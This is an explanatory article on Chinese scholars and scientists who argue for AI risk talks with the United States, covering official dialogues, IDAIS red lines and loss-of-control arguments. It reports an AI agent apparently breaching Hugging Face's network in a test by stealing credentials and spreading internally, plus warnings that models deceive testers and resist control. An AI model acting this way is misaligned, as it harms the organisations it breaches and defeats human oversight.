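# Chinese arguments for AI risk talks with the United States

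## Who in China argues for AI risk talks, and what talks have there been?

Since the late 2010s, a loose group of Chinese strategists, computer scientists and technology policy scholars, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have publicly argued that China should discuss the risks of artificial intelligence with the United States. Their concerns include terrorists using AI to attack computer networks or make pathogens, military systems that push a crisis towards war, and loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions and that people cannot correct or stop. The Chinese government itself has held few talks with the United States. The two sides met in Geneva in May 2024, then did not meet again for two years. Talks restarted in 2026, a step the two presidents discussed at three summits.

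Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks are unofficial and involve scholars, former officials and other experts, who can propose an idea without committing anyone to it. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders. China and the United States have held a Track 1.5 dialogue since 2023, and its third session, in Beijing on 25 August 2026, had AI cooperation on the agenda and the Asia Society among the American participants, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026).

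The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning no accidents, and security, meaning no hostile acts. *Guojia anquan* is national security, but *rengong zhineng anquan* can mean either AI safety or AI security. A translator has to pick one, and the choice can change what an English reader takes a Chinese speaker to be proposing. Chinese institutes that run *anquan* tests on AI models look for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image, and they also check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. An American specialist would classify the first kind of test as censorship and the second as safety.

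### The proponents

Fu Ying (傅莹) has the highest political rank among the proponents and is the only one who can speak to foreign ministers as a former colleague. She was a vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to the United Kingdom, later chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, and was the first chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

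Two younger strategists at CISS do more of the detailed writing. Xiao Qian (肖茜), its deputy director, published an article on 12 May 2026, the day before Donald Trump began a visit to China, in which she argued against the idea of an "AI race" because it hides how closely the two countries' AI development is connected. She thinks a sweeping cooperation framework is unrealistic and wants narrow technical exchanges. Sun Chenghao (孙成昊) starts from the one thing the two governments had already agreed on, their 2024 understanding that humans keep control of nuclear weapons, and asks how to extend it. Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红), deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, is the most guarded of the four. She favours reciprocal exchange but says China would refuse to join risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

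Other advocates have standing as scientists. Andrew Yao (姚期智) is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He spent much of his career in the United States before moving to Tsinghua, and he is an academician (院士) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the top honour in Chinese science. Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) was a senior executive at Microsoft and then president of the search company Baidu before founding Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Zhang and Zeng both signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 in which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhou Bowen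 (周伯文), once a senior executive at the retailer JD.com, took over the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2024. The laboratory has state backing and trains its own large models, so he is a developer of AI as well as a scientist worried about it.

Xue Lan (薛澜), a governance scholar who argues for talks, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and chairs the expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He probably has more regular access than any other proponent to the people who draft Chinese regulation.

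Support for talks extends beyond these nine. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai (赵海) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, urged the two governments to revive their AI dialogue. In early December, at a forum in Hong Kong, several prominent Chinese AI experts rejected calls by the heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development, but spoke favorably of working with the United States on safety. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, says that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else. Xue Lan, who moderated, said AI systems have already begun helping to build their successors, though he too preferred constant monitoring of models to a slowdown.

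### The institutions that connect them

CISS, which opened in 2018, is the main Chinese host of Track II work on military AI. Since 2019, it and its American partner, the Brookings Institution in Washington, have brought together former officials, retired officers and technologists. The Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue Lan is based, works on civilian rules and on the UN. Tsinghua and universities in Hong Kong and Singapore jointly hold the yearly forum that met in Hong Kong. The scientists have their own Track II venue, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang convened in 2023 with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

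The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings together many of these people. It opened in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, and its leaders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had founded since 2023. Unlike the British and American institutes, which began as new government bodies that test advanced models themselves, CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, found few signs of it taking on work within China.

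Its members include universities, most prominently Tsinghua; government-backed laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai; and research units of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Some members test models, though the quality of the tests is hard to judge from outside. The ministry's China Center for Information Industry Development stands out because it coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and had done little on AI policy abroad. Singer and colleagues guess that the centre may provide administrative support or may be there to represent industrial development among people who work on safety.

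The body's name is further evidence of this. Its Chinese name, 人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and calls the body an "association", which is a less modest term than "research network".

The association's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship to the state. Its listed phone number and address are both at Tsinghua. The ambiguity about its status lets the government have representatives at foreign meetings without naming one institution as its official safety regulator, and it lets the scholars hold a national title while keeping their university posts.

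Concordia AI (安远AI), a small Beijing-based social enterprise, is further from the state. It advises on AI safety, brings Chinese and foreign experts together and publishes surveys of the Chinese debate in English. Much of what foreigners know about that debate comes through Concordia. The views of Xiao, Sun, Cai and Zhao given above, for example, come from *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the May 2026 issue of its newsletter, aisafetychina. Concordia wants the two countries to cooperate on safety, so its selection shows what supporters of talks were writing that week, but not how common their opinion was.

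### What a Chinese scholar may say in public

Tsinghua and Fudan are state universities, and in each a Communist Party committee ranks above the president. Chinese academics know a Party maxim that research has no forbidden zones but publicity has discipline. In practice, scholars can advise the leadership fairly frankly in private, but in print they stay within the positions it has announced. They have the most freedom to publish on subjects where it has announced nothing specific, and AI risk has been one of these. The leadership had said that AI should stay under human control and that China favoured cooperation, but not with whom, on what or how soon. Zhao's appeal at Davos, four months before the two governments agreed to talk, contradicted nothing that Beijing had said.

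This latitude makes scholars useful to officials. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China's system and often advise senior leaders. Officials can let a professor try out a proposal, watch how Washington reacts and disown it without consequences. A published article by Xiao or Sun is therefore good evidence that its argument is permissible, but weak evidence that anyone in government has adopted it. Concordia's newsletter likewise cautions that the views it collects are not official policy, though they help shape the domestic debate.

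Some Chinese institutes are closer to the government than others. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. On 13 May 2026 it argued in an essay that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance of AI. More people handle an essay published under the institute's own name than a professor's column, so it is stronger evidence of official thinking, but it does not commit the government to anything. The government makes commitments through the foreign and commerce ministries, ambassadors, and Xi Jinping's own words as reported by Xinhua, the state news agency. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, was speaking for the state when he proposed before the May summit that the two countries should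 "check brakes before setting off".

### The official talks

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to government talks on the risks of advanced AI when they met outside San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in what the Chinese foreign ministry called the first meeting of the intergovernmental AI dialogue. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science, industry, planning and cyberspace agencies.

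Little came of the meeting, partly because of who each side sent. Washington sent technology specialists to discuss technical risk. Beijing sent a delegation led by a diplomat responsible for the whole relationship with the United States, including American controls on the sale of advanced chips. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither side announced a date for a second meeting, and the American election was six months away.

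Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024. aisafetychina credits the Geneva dialogue for this, which is plausible but hard to show because the talks lasted only a day. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risk until spring 2026.

The freeze ended when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue, but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He thought they could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. *中美将举行人工智能对话* (李, 2026), on the state portal China.com.cn, reports that as late as 7 September the Chinese side, when asked whether a dialogue was coming, answered only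 that the two countries were in contact on AI.

The meeting took place later that month as part of the two countries' trade consultations, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. Three days later He Yadong, the commerce ministry's spokesman, confirmed that the negotiators had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations, according to 第一财经's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade negotiations, presided.

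The talks are the "first" only in the new channel, since the two countries had already met in Geneva. The change of channel matters more than whether the talks were first. A vice premier far outranks a foreign ministry department head like Yang Tao and can settle things that Yang could not. But AI risk is now discussed alongside tariffs and soybeans. The trade truce between the two countries runs only to 10 January 2027, and if it lapses, the AI talks lose the mechanism through which they are held.

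Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. The presidents agreed to establish an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep in touch with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue and that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

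The framework produced in Washington contained very little, and the Chinese negotiators seem to have known this. An unnamed person on their side blamed a shortage of time and said that the two countries would turn to specific questions in November, according to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account that belongs to China's state broadcaster. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the description fits what both governments published. The account also listed what an incident channel would need before it could work: rules on which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not.

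As far as was publicly known, none of this was in place when the presidents next met. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also cautioned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

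Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought safeguards were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*.

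The most concrete result emerged only after the meeting, when Bessent, who had taken part, told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains such an agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work. So far it rests on Bessent's recollection, though it is consistent with what Xi said about human control in general.

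The Shenzhen meeting was not the round of talks that the presidents had promised for November. On 24 November, the caption to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described that round as upcoming. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*, reports that both sides confirmed a meeting for 27 November, with preparations again running through the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or, if they did, what they settled. The presidents can next take up the matter themselves at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

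## Why do Chinese scientists say that loss of control threatens everyone?

The scientists among the proponents start from the technology and arrive at diplomacy last. Few of them set out the whole argument in one place, but it has four steps:

1. AI systems far more capable than today's may act against human aims.
2. Nobody has a proven method of preventing this.
3. The harm would cross borders, whichever country built the system.
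4. The United States and China, as the leading developers, therefore have to cooperate.

The scientists disagree about how soon the danger will come and what to do about it. They spend less time on why a shared danger should lead to cooperation, although the case for talks depends on that link.

### Zeng Yi: "Better slow than sorry"

Zeng Yi has made the fullest case that loss of control threatens everyone, in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily published English excerpts in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development*. Some AI pioneers had recently backed an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence.

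Zeng treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence as different in kind. He uses AGI to mean a tool that approaches or reaches human ability over a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence would surpass people in everything, and he thinks of it as a life-like entity with its own consciousness, many of whose thoughts and actions people could not understand. Nobody can know beforehand whether it would be altruistic or malevolent. Even without malice, its capabilities could turn a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.

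This definition includes consciousness, which the argument does not require. A system can skillfully pursue a wrong goal without being conscious, so readers who doubt that machines will ever be conscious can still accept the warning about goals.

Developers now teach models human values partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rated highly. Zeng expects this to fail with superintelligence. The usual reason is that people can only reward what they can judge, and he thinks they would not understand much of what a superintelligence did. He would rather AI develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than obey rules imposed from outside. He calls this an ideal vision and offers no method for achieving it.

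So he asks developers to slow down and lay a foundation for safety first. He thinks repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation, so his argument for slowing down is about superintelligence, not AI in general. This still goes further than official policy, because the Chinese government rejects calls to slow development, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

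On 29 April 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, Zeng repeated his central claim to an American audience at a Capitol panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng and Xue Lan joined online, and the panel also included the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical way to do it. Xue said that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

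Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence. MIRI chose quotations that help its cause, but Zeng has held this view for years. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. In a March 2024 interview, he said a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants.

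### Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin

MIRI records that Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. If he is right, it becomes much harder to prove that any method of control works. Developers learn whether a model is safe largely by testing it, and a model that can deceive its testers can pass tests it should fail.

In Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao notes that several experts expect AGI to be hard to control and says that nobody can predict how AI will change society. But he thinks people everywhere can live better if safety governance works. He recommends Shanghai, where he heads a research institute, as a centre for that work.

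Andrew Yao gave his gravest warning in October 2023, when he and Xue Lan joined Yao's fellow Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as co-authors of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The paper lists human extinction among the possible results of unchecked AI development and asks large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, regards Yao as perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China.

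When Zhang Ya-Qin, the former industry executive, helped launch the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, he also said that governments and companies must invest heavily in safety research and engineering for the most advanced systems, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

### Where the scientists disagree

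The Chinese-language debate is less uniform than the joint statements. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an English-language newsletter essay, finds three senior figures thoughtful but often vague in their Chinese speeches and papers.

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been writing since 2015 about machines that surpass people. He hoped then that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people would eventually merge with it, though he allowed that it might turn out to be a devil. In a 2021 paper, he and six colleagues traced the risks of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "consciousness" that nobody can control.

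This appears to be the 2021 paper that Sheehan attributes to Gao Wen, since the subject and date match. It considers an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and argues that the result would inevitably be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. Yet Gao said in 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility, and at the Hong Kong forum in December 2026 he put development above everything else. A scientist who thinks the danger is far off can accept that uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe and still see no urgent need for talks.

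Others also disagree about timing. Huang has consistently expected AGI around 2045. Krueger, who sat on the Sanders panel with Zeng, thinks the laboratories could build superintelligence within five years at their present pace, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours restraint in American foreign policy. If Huang is right, governments have two decades to find a method of control, but on Krueger's estimate, two or three rounds of slow diplomacy could take up all the available time.

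Huang has also changed which remedies he emphasizes. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months. By mid-2025 he was arguing that AI should not be held back for being too capable, and that the answer was stronger safeguards. Logogram points out that his academy has not produced much safety research.

Zhou Bowen wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because equal progress would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. His Shanghai laboratory does more than most in China to test models for dangerous capabilities. It has also proposed a ladder of safety techniques. On the lowest rung, training on examples gives a model roughly acceptable behaviour. Higher up, people can inspect the system and intervene, and at the top the system reflects on its own conduct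 and corrects its understanding of human values. Logogram objects that some rungs, such as interpreting a model's internal workings, are research goals, not techniques that anyone can apply today. The criticism is fair, and it supports Zeng, because a laboratory that has worked hard on the problem still has no proven solution.

Zhang Bo (张钹), who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, thinks people have already lost control of AI. He said in 2022 that he had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence, but it happened while they were still rudimentary. He counts hard-to-control neural networks and harms such as deepfake fraud as loss of control, which is a much lower threshold than a system nobody can stop. He also thinks better engineering cannot entirely solve the problem, because an intelligent machine must have some freedom and a machine with freedom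 will not obey completely. He would deal with deliberate misuse through law and public pressure, and with accidents through rigorous evaluation at every stage from research to use. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safety products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

Zhang Bo and Zeng come close to contradicting each other on AI self-awareness. Zeng hopes that a self-aware AI could develop real altruism. Zhang Bo thinks machines don't need self-awareness and warns of catastrophe if they acquire a "subjective consciousness". Logogram suggests that he means something like long-term goals combined with strategic planning. On that reading, Zeng hopes to make safe a property that Zhang Bo would rather not build.

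These remedies give different reasons to talk to Washington. A Chinese laboratory can build Huang's shield or follow Zhou's 45-degree line without American agreement, although it would learn faster by exchanging findings with American laboratories. Zeng's proposal to slow down most needs an agreement, because a country that slows alone gives its rival the lead. It is also the hardest of the three to reconcile with Chinese policy.

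### What the International Dialogues agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have been held five times, and each meeting has ended with a joint statement signed by senior Chinese and Western scientists.

Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), who then chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the statement from the group's first meeting, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The signatories called AI safety a global public good and said that governments, above all those of the leading AI nations, had a duty to prevent the worst outcomes and restrain reckless competition. They wanted developers to register powerful models and submit to independent audits, and any system that crossed a defined red line to be shut down at once, along with all its copies. The English text, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published beside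 the Chinese, says AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese text uses *jiang* (将), "will". The difference may be a translator's choice, but it is hard to argue that anyone softened the warning for readers in China.

The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, filled in the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

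- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system may make copies of itself, or better versions, only if people expressly agree and take part.
- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Help with weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
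- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

The signatories would require developers to show that their systems would not cross a red line. Countries would register large models and training runs within their borders, and a company could sell abroad only if an international audit found that its country's rules met a common standard. The red line on self-improvement allows improvement with human approval and assistance, so laboratories could keep using models to help build their successors under human direction, as they already do.

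The Beijing statement also had the broadest Chinese support up to that point. IDAIS lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Huang, Xue Lan and Fu Ying among the signatories. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed. The next day the scientists took the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The meeting was private, and FAR.AI is a research nonprofit that helped to launch the Dialogues, so this is an organiser's account. No government adopted the red lines.

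In Venice in September 2024, the group said that science had not yet found a way to control and safeguard such advanced intelligence, which is the second step of the argument. Its recommendations, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, were that states set up an international body to bring their safety authorities together and agree on minimum preparations, including model registration and "tripwires" that trigger action. Independent funds would pay for research on safety and on verification, or ways for one country to check another's claims. Yao, Zeng, Xue and Fu signed the statement, as did Tang Jie (唐杰), Zhipu's chief scientist.

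The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. The signatories declared that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for verifiable global red lines and for systems designed to be safe from the outset. Wei Kai (魏凯), who signed alongside Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu, directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. His signature tied the statement more closely to the state than professors' signatures alone would have. At that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, separately warned that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

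The London meeting of April 2026 shifted the focus from loss of control to malicious attacks. Its statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year, with biological misuse not far behind. They mentioned loss of control at the end, as one of the broader risks to come, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

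Leading with misuse gave the scientists common ground with officials, because two rival governments can more easily agree that terrorists should not have a weapon than that their own laboratories may be building something uncontrollable. Four weeks later Bessent used the signatories' term, "non-state actors", when he described the aim of the official talks, though there is no evidence that he took it from them. The new emphasis also left less space for loss of control, the danger that had first brought the scientists together.

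The signatories are self-selected, and many of the same people sign at meeting after meeting. Their statements show that a stable group of very senior Chinese scientists takes loss of control seriously, but they are weak evidence of what the rest of the profession thinks. Gao's remarks suggest that some influential scientists have doubts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The scientists' hypothetical had a real example in July 2026. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large share of the world's publicly available AI models, found that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the system entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company did not yet know whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026)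 confirmed that its own models had done this during a test.

In September, CISS strategist Xiao Qian cited the episode in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She wrote that an OpenAI agent had "reportedly" escaped and that people had finally contained it with the help of an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. She concluded that autonomous agents are becoming more capable and that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly, adding that "AI risks do not stop at national borders."

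Hugging Face's account supports only part of what she wrote. Its staff wanted an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. They then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. With it, they took hours instead of days to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the attacker had touched.

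Hugging Face separately lists the steps that ended the intrusion: closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. It does not mention GLM-5.2 there. The model's analysis probably helped staff decide which credentials to replace, so "assistance" is defensible in a loose sense. But staff used the Chinese model to investigate the attack, and Xiao's sentence makes it sound as if the model helped block it. Fortune (2026) similarly reported that Hugging Face had turned to Chinese AI to "fend off" the attack.

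Her word "cooperation" is harder to defend. Hugging Face ran a published model on its own machines, and nothing in its account suggests that Z.ai or any Chinese official took part. The episode is good evidence that freely available models can help defenders abroad, but it does little to show that governments cooperated or needed to.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to study malicious code without safety restrictions. Anyone else could use it without them too, so the property that made the model useful also makes it dangerous. Three months earlier, the scientists in London had urged governments and developers to delay releasing models with dangerous cyber capabilities until they had assessed the risks, especially if the weights would be public, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Chinese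 companies are among the leading publishers of open-weight models. If Beijing followed the advice of Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, defenders abroad might have to wait longer for the next GLM.

The break-in supports the first step of the argument, because AI systems did something their developer had not intended and defeated a competent company's defences for a time. But people found the intrusion and ended it, so it was not loss of control in the full sense. It also did not show harm crossing from one rival country to the other, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American. Xiao has to infer, reasonably, that a system that can get from one company's network into another's could do the same to a company in Shenzhen.

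### Why talk, if each side could act alone?

Even if the scientists are right that a system out of control in either country would endanger both, talks might achieve nothing. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore argues that both countries would be safer with restraint but that each speeds up for fear of the other, a problem economists call the prisoner's dilemma. Sheehan has described an alternative to talks, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, so that they have room to proceed carefully. CBS News reported all three positions in September 2026.

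In a February interview, Zeng responded to the hope that a country could lead AI development more safely than its rivals. In China Daily's excerpts, he concedes that a country might build the first superintelligence without international cooperation, but says that making it safe for all humanity would require countries to work together.

A simple calculation shows why he may be right. Suppose that the most advanced system in each country independently has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is then 19 per cent. If China made its own system perfectly safe, it would still face a 10 per cent chance of disaster from the American one. If the United States led and made its own system safe, it would face the same risk once China caught up, unless it stopped China from building such a system or shared its safety method. These numbers are invented, but whatever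 the exact risk, neither country can remove the danger alone while the other keeps building.

A "global public good" benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, so everyone is tempted to contribute too little. If China and the United States worked on AI safety separately, each would bear the full burden of its own caution while the other enjoyed part of the benefit, and both would probably do less than they should. An agreement to share the burden could correct that, provided each side could see that the other was keeping to it.

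The hardest part is verifying that the other side complies. The Venice signatories recognised this when they asked for research on verification and pointed out that trusted methods of checking had allowed hostile states to make agreements before. Most of the tools they wanted did not exist. Without them, a promise to slow down would do little to free either side from the prisoner's dilemma, because each would suspect the other of cheating.

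Some kinds of contact are worthwhile even without trust. Xiao worries that a government might mistake another country's AI failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A country cannot prevent that mistake alone because the other country has the information it needs, so she proposes that the relevant agencies name emergency contact points for AI incidents. Sharing safety technology can also be worthwhile without trust. Sheehan recalls that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, reasoning that some safety devices are worth giving even to an adversary. In 2024 he could find nothing comparable for AI that either country could offer the other.

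## How does the official idea of a shared human future support the case?

Scientists who warn that uncontrolled AI would endanger every country can point to a phrase the Chinese leadership already uses. The "community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*) is China's official name for the world order it says it wants. The idea resembles the scientists' claim that no country can escape a catastrophe alone, but it also includes commitments to national sovereignty and the right to develop, which sometimes conflict with what the scientists are asking for.

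### Where the phrase comes from

"Community of destiny" began as a term of abuse in Communist China. Qian (2019), in *The Birth of a Foreign Policy Catchphrase*, traces its arrival to translations of Stalin, who had attacked an Austrian socialist for defining nations that way. After Mao's death it took on a positive meaning, and in the 1980s the People's Daily used it for mutually beneficial business ties, such as those between Japanese companies and farmers. The earliest use of the full phrase that Qian found, with "mankind" included, is in a January 1989 economics journal article by Yang Yunzhong, who argued that advanced science and technology had bound humanity into one community and that war could no longer achieve its aims. There is no evidence that later officials had read the article.

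An early diplomatic use of the phrase "community of common destiny" concerned the United States. In a January 2009 article, Henry Kissinger urged leaders in Washington and Beijing to shape relations across the Pacific into "a design for a common destiny". When the People's Daily reported on the article that April, it changed his wording to "community of common destiny".

Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, used the phrase "community of common destiny" in 2007 for mainland China and Taiwan. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reads this as implying that two politically different entities could still get on reasonably well. Hu added "mankind" in November 2012, in his last report to a Party congress, where he said that a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others. Xi Jinping succeeded him that month. In Moscow in March 2013,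 Xi said that countries depended on one another as never before, and he used the phrase at the United Nations in September 2015. By 2017 it appeared in his speeches more often than "Belt and Road", his infrastructure programme. China's legislature wrote it into the state constitution in March 2018. That year Yang Jiechi, then the Politburo member responsible for foreign policy, called building such a community the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Community of Common Destiny For All Mankind*.

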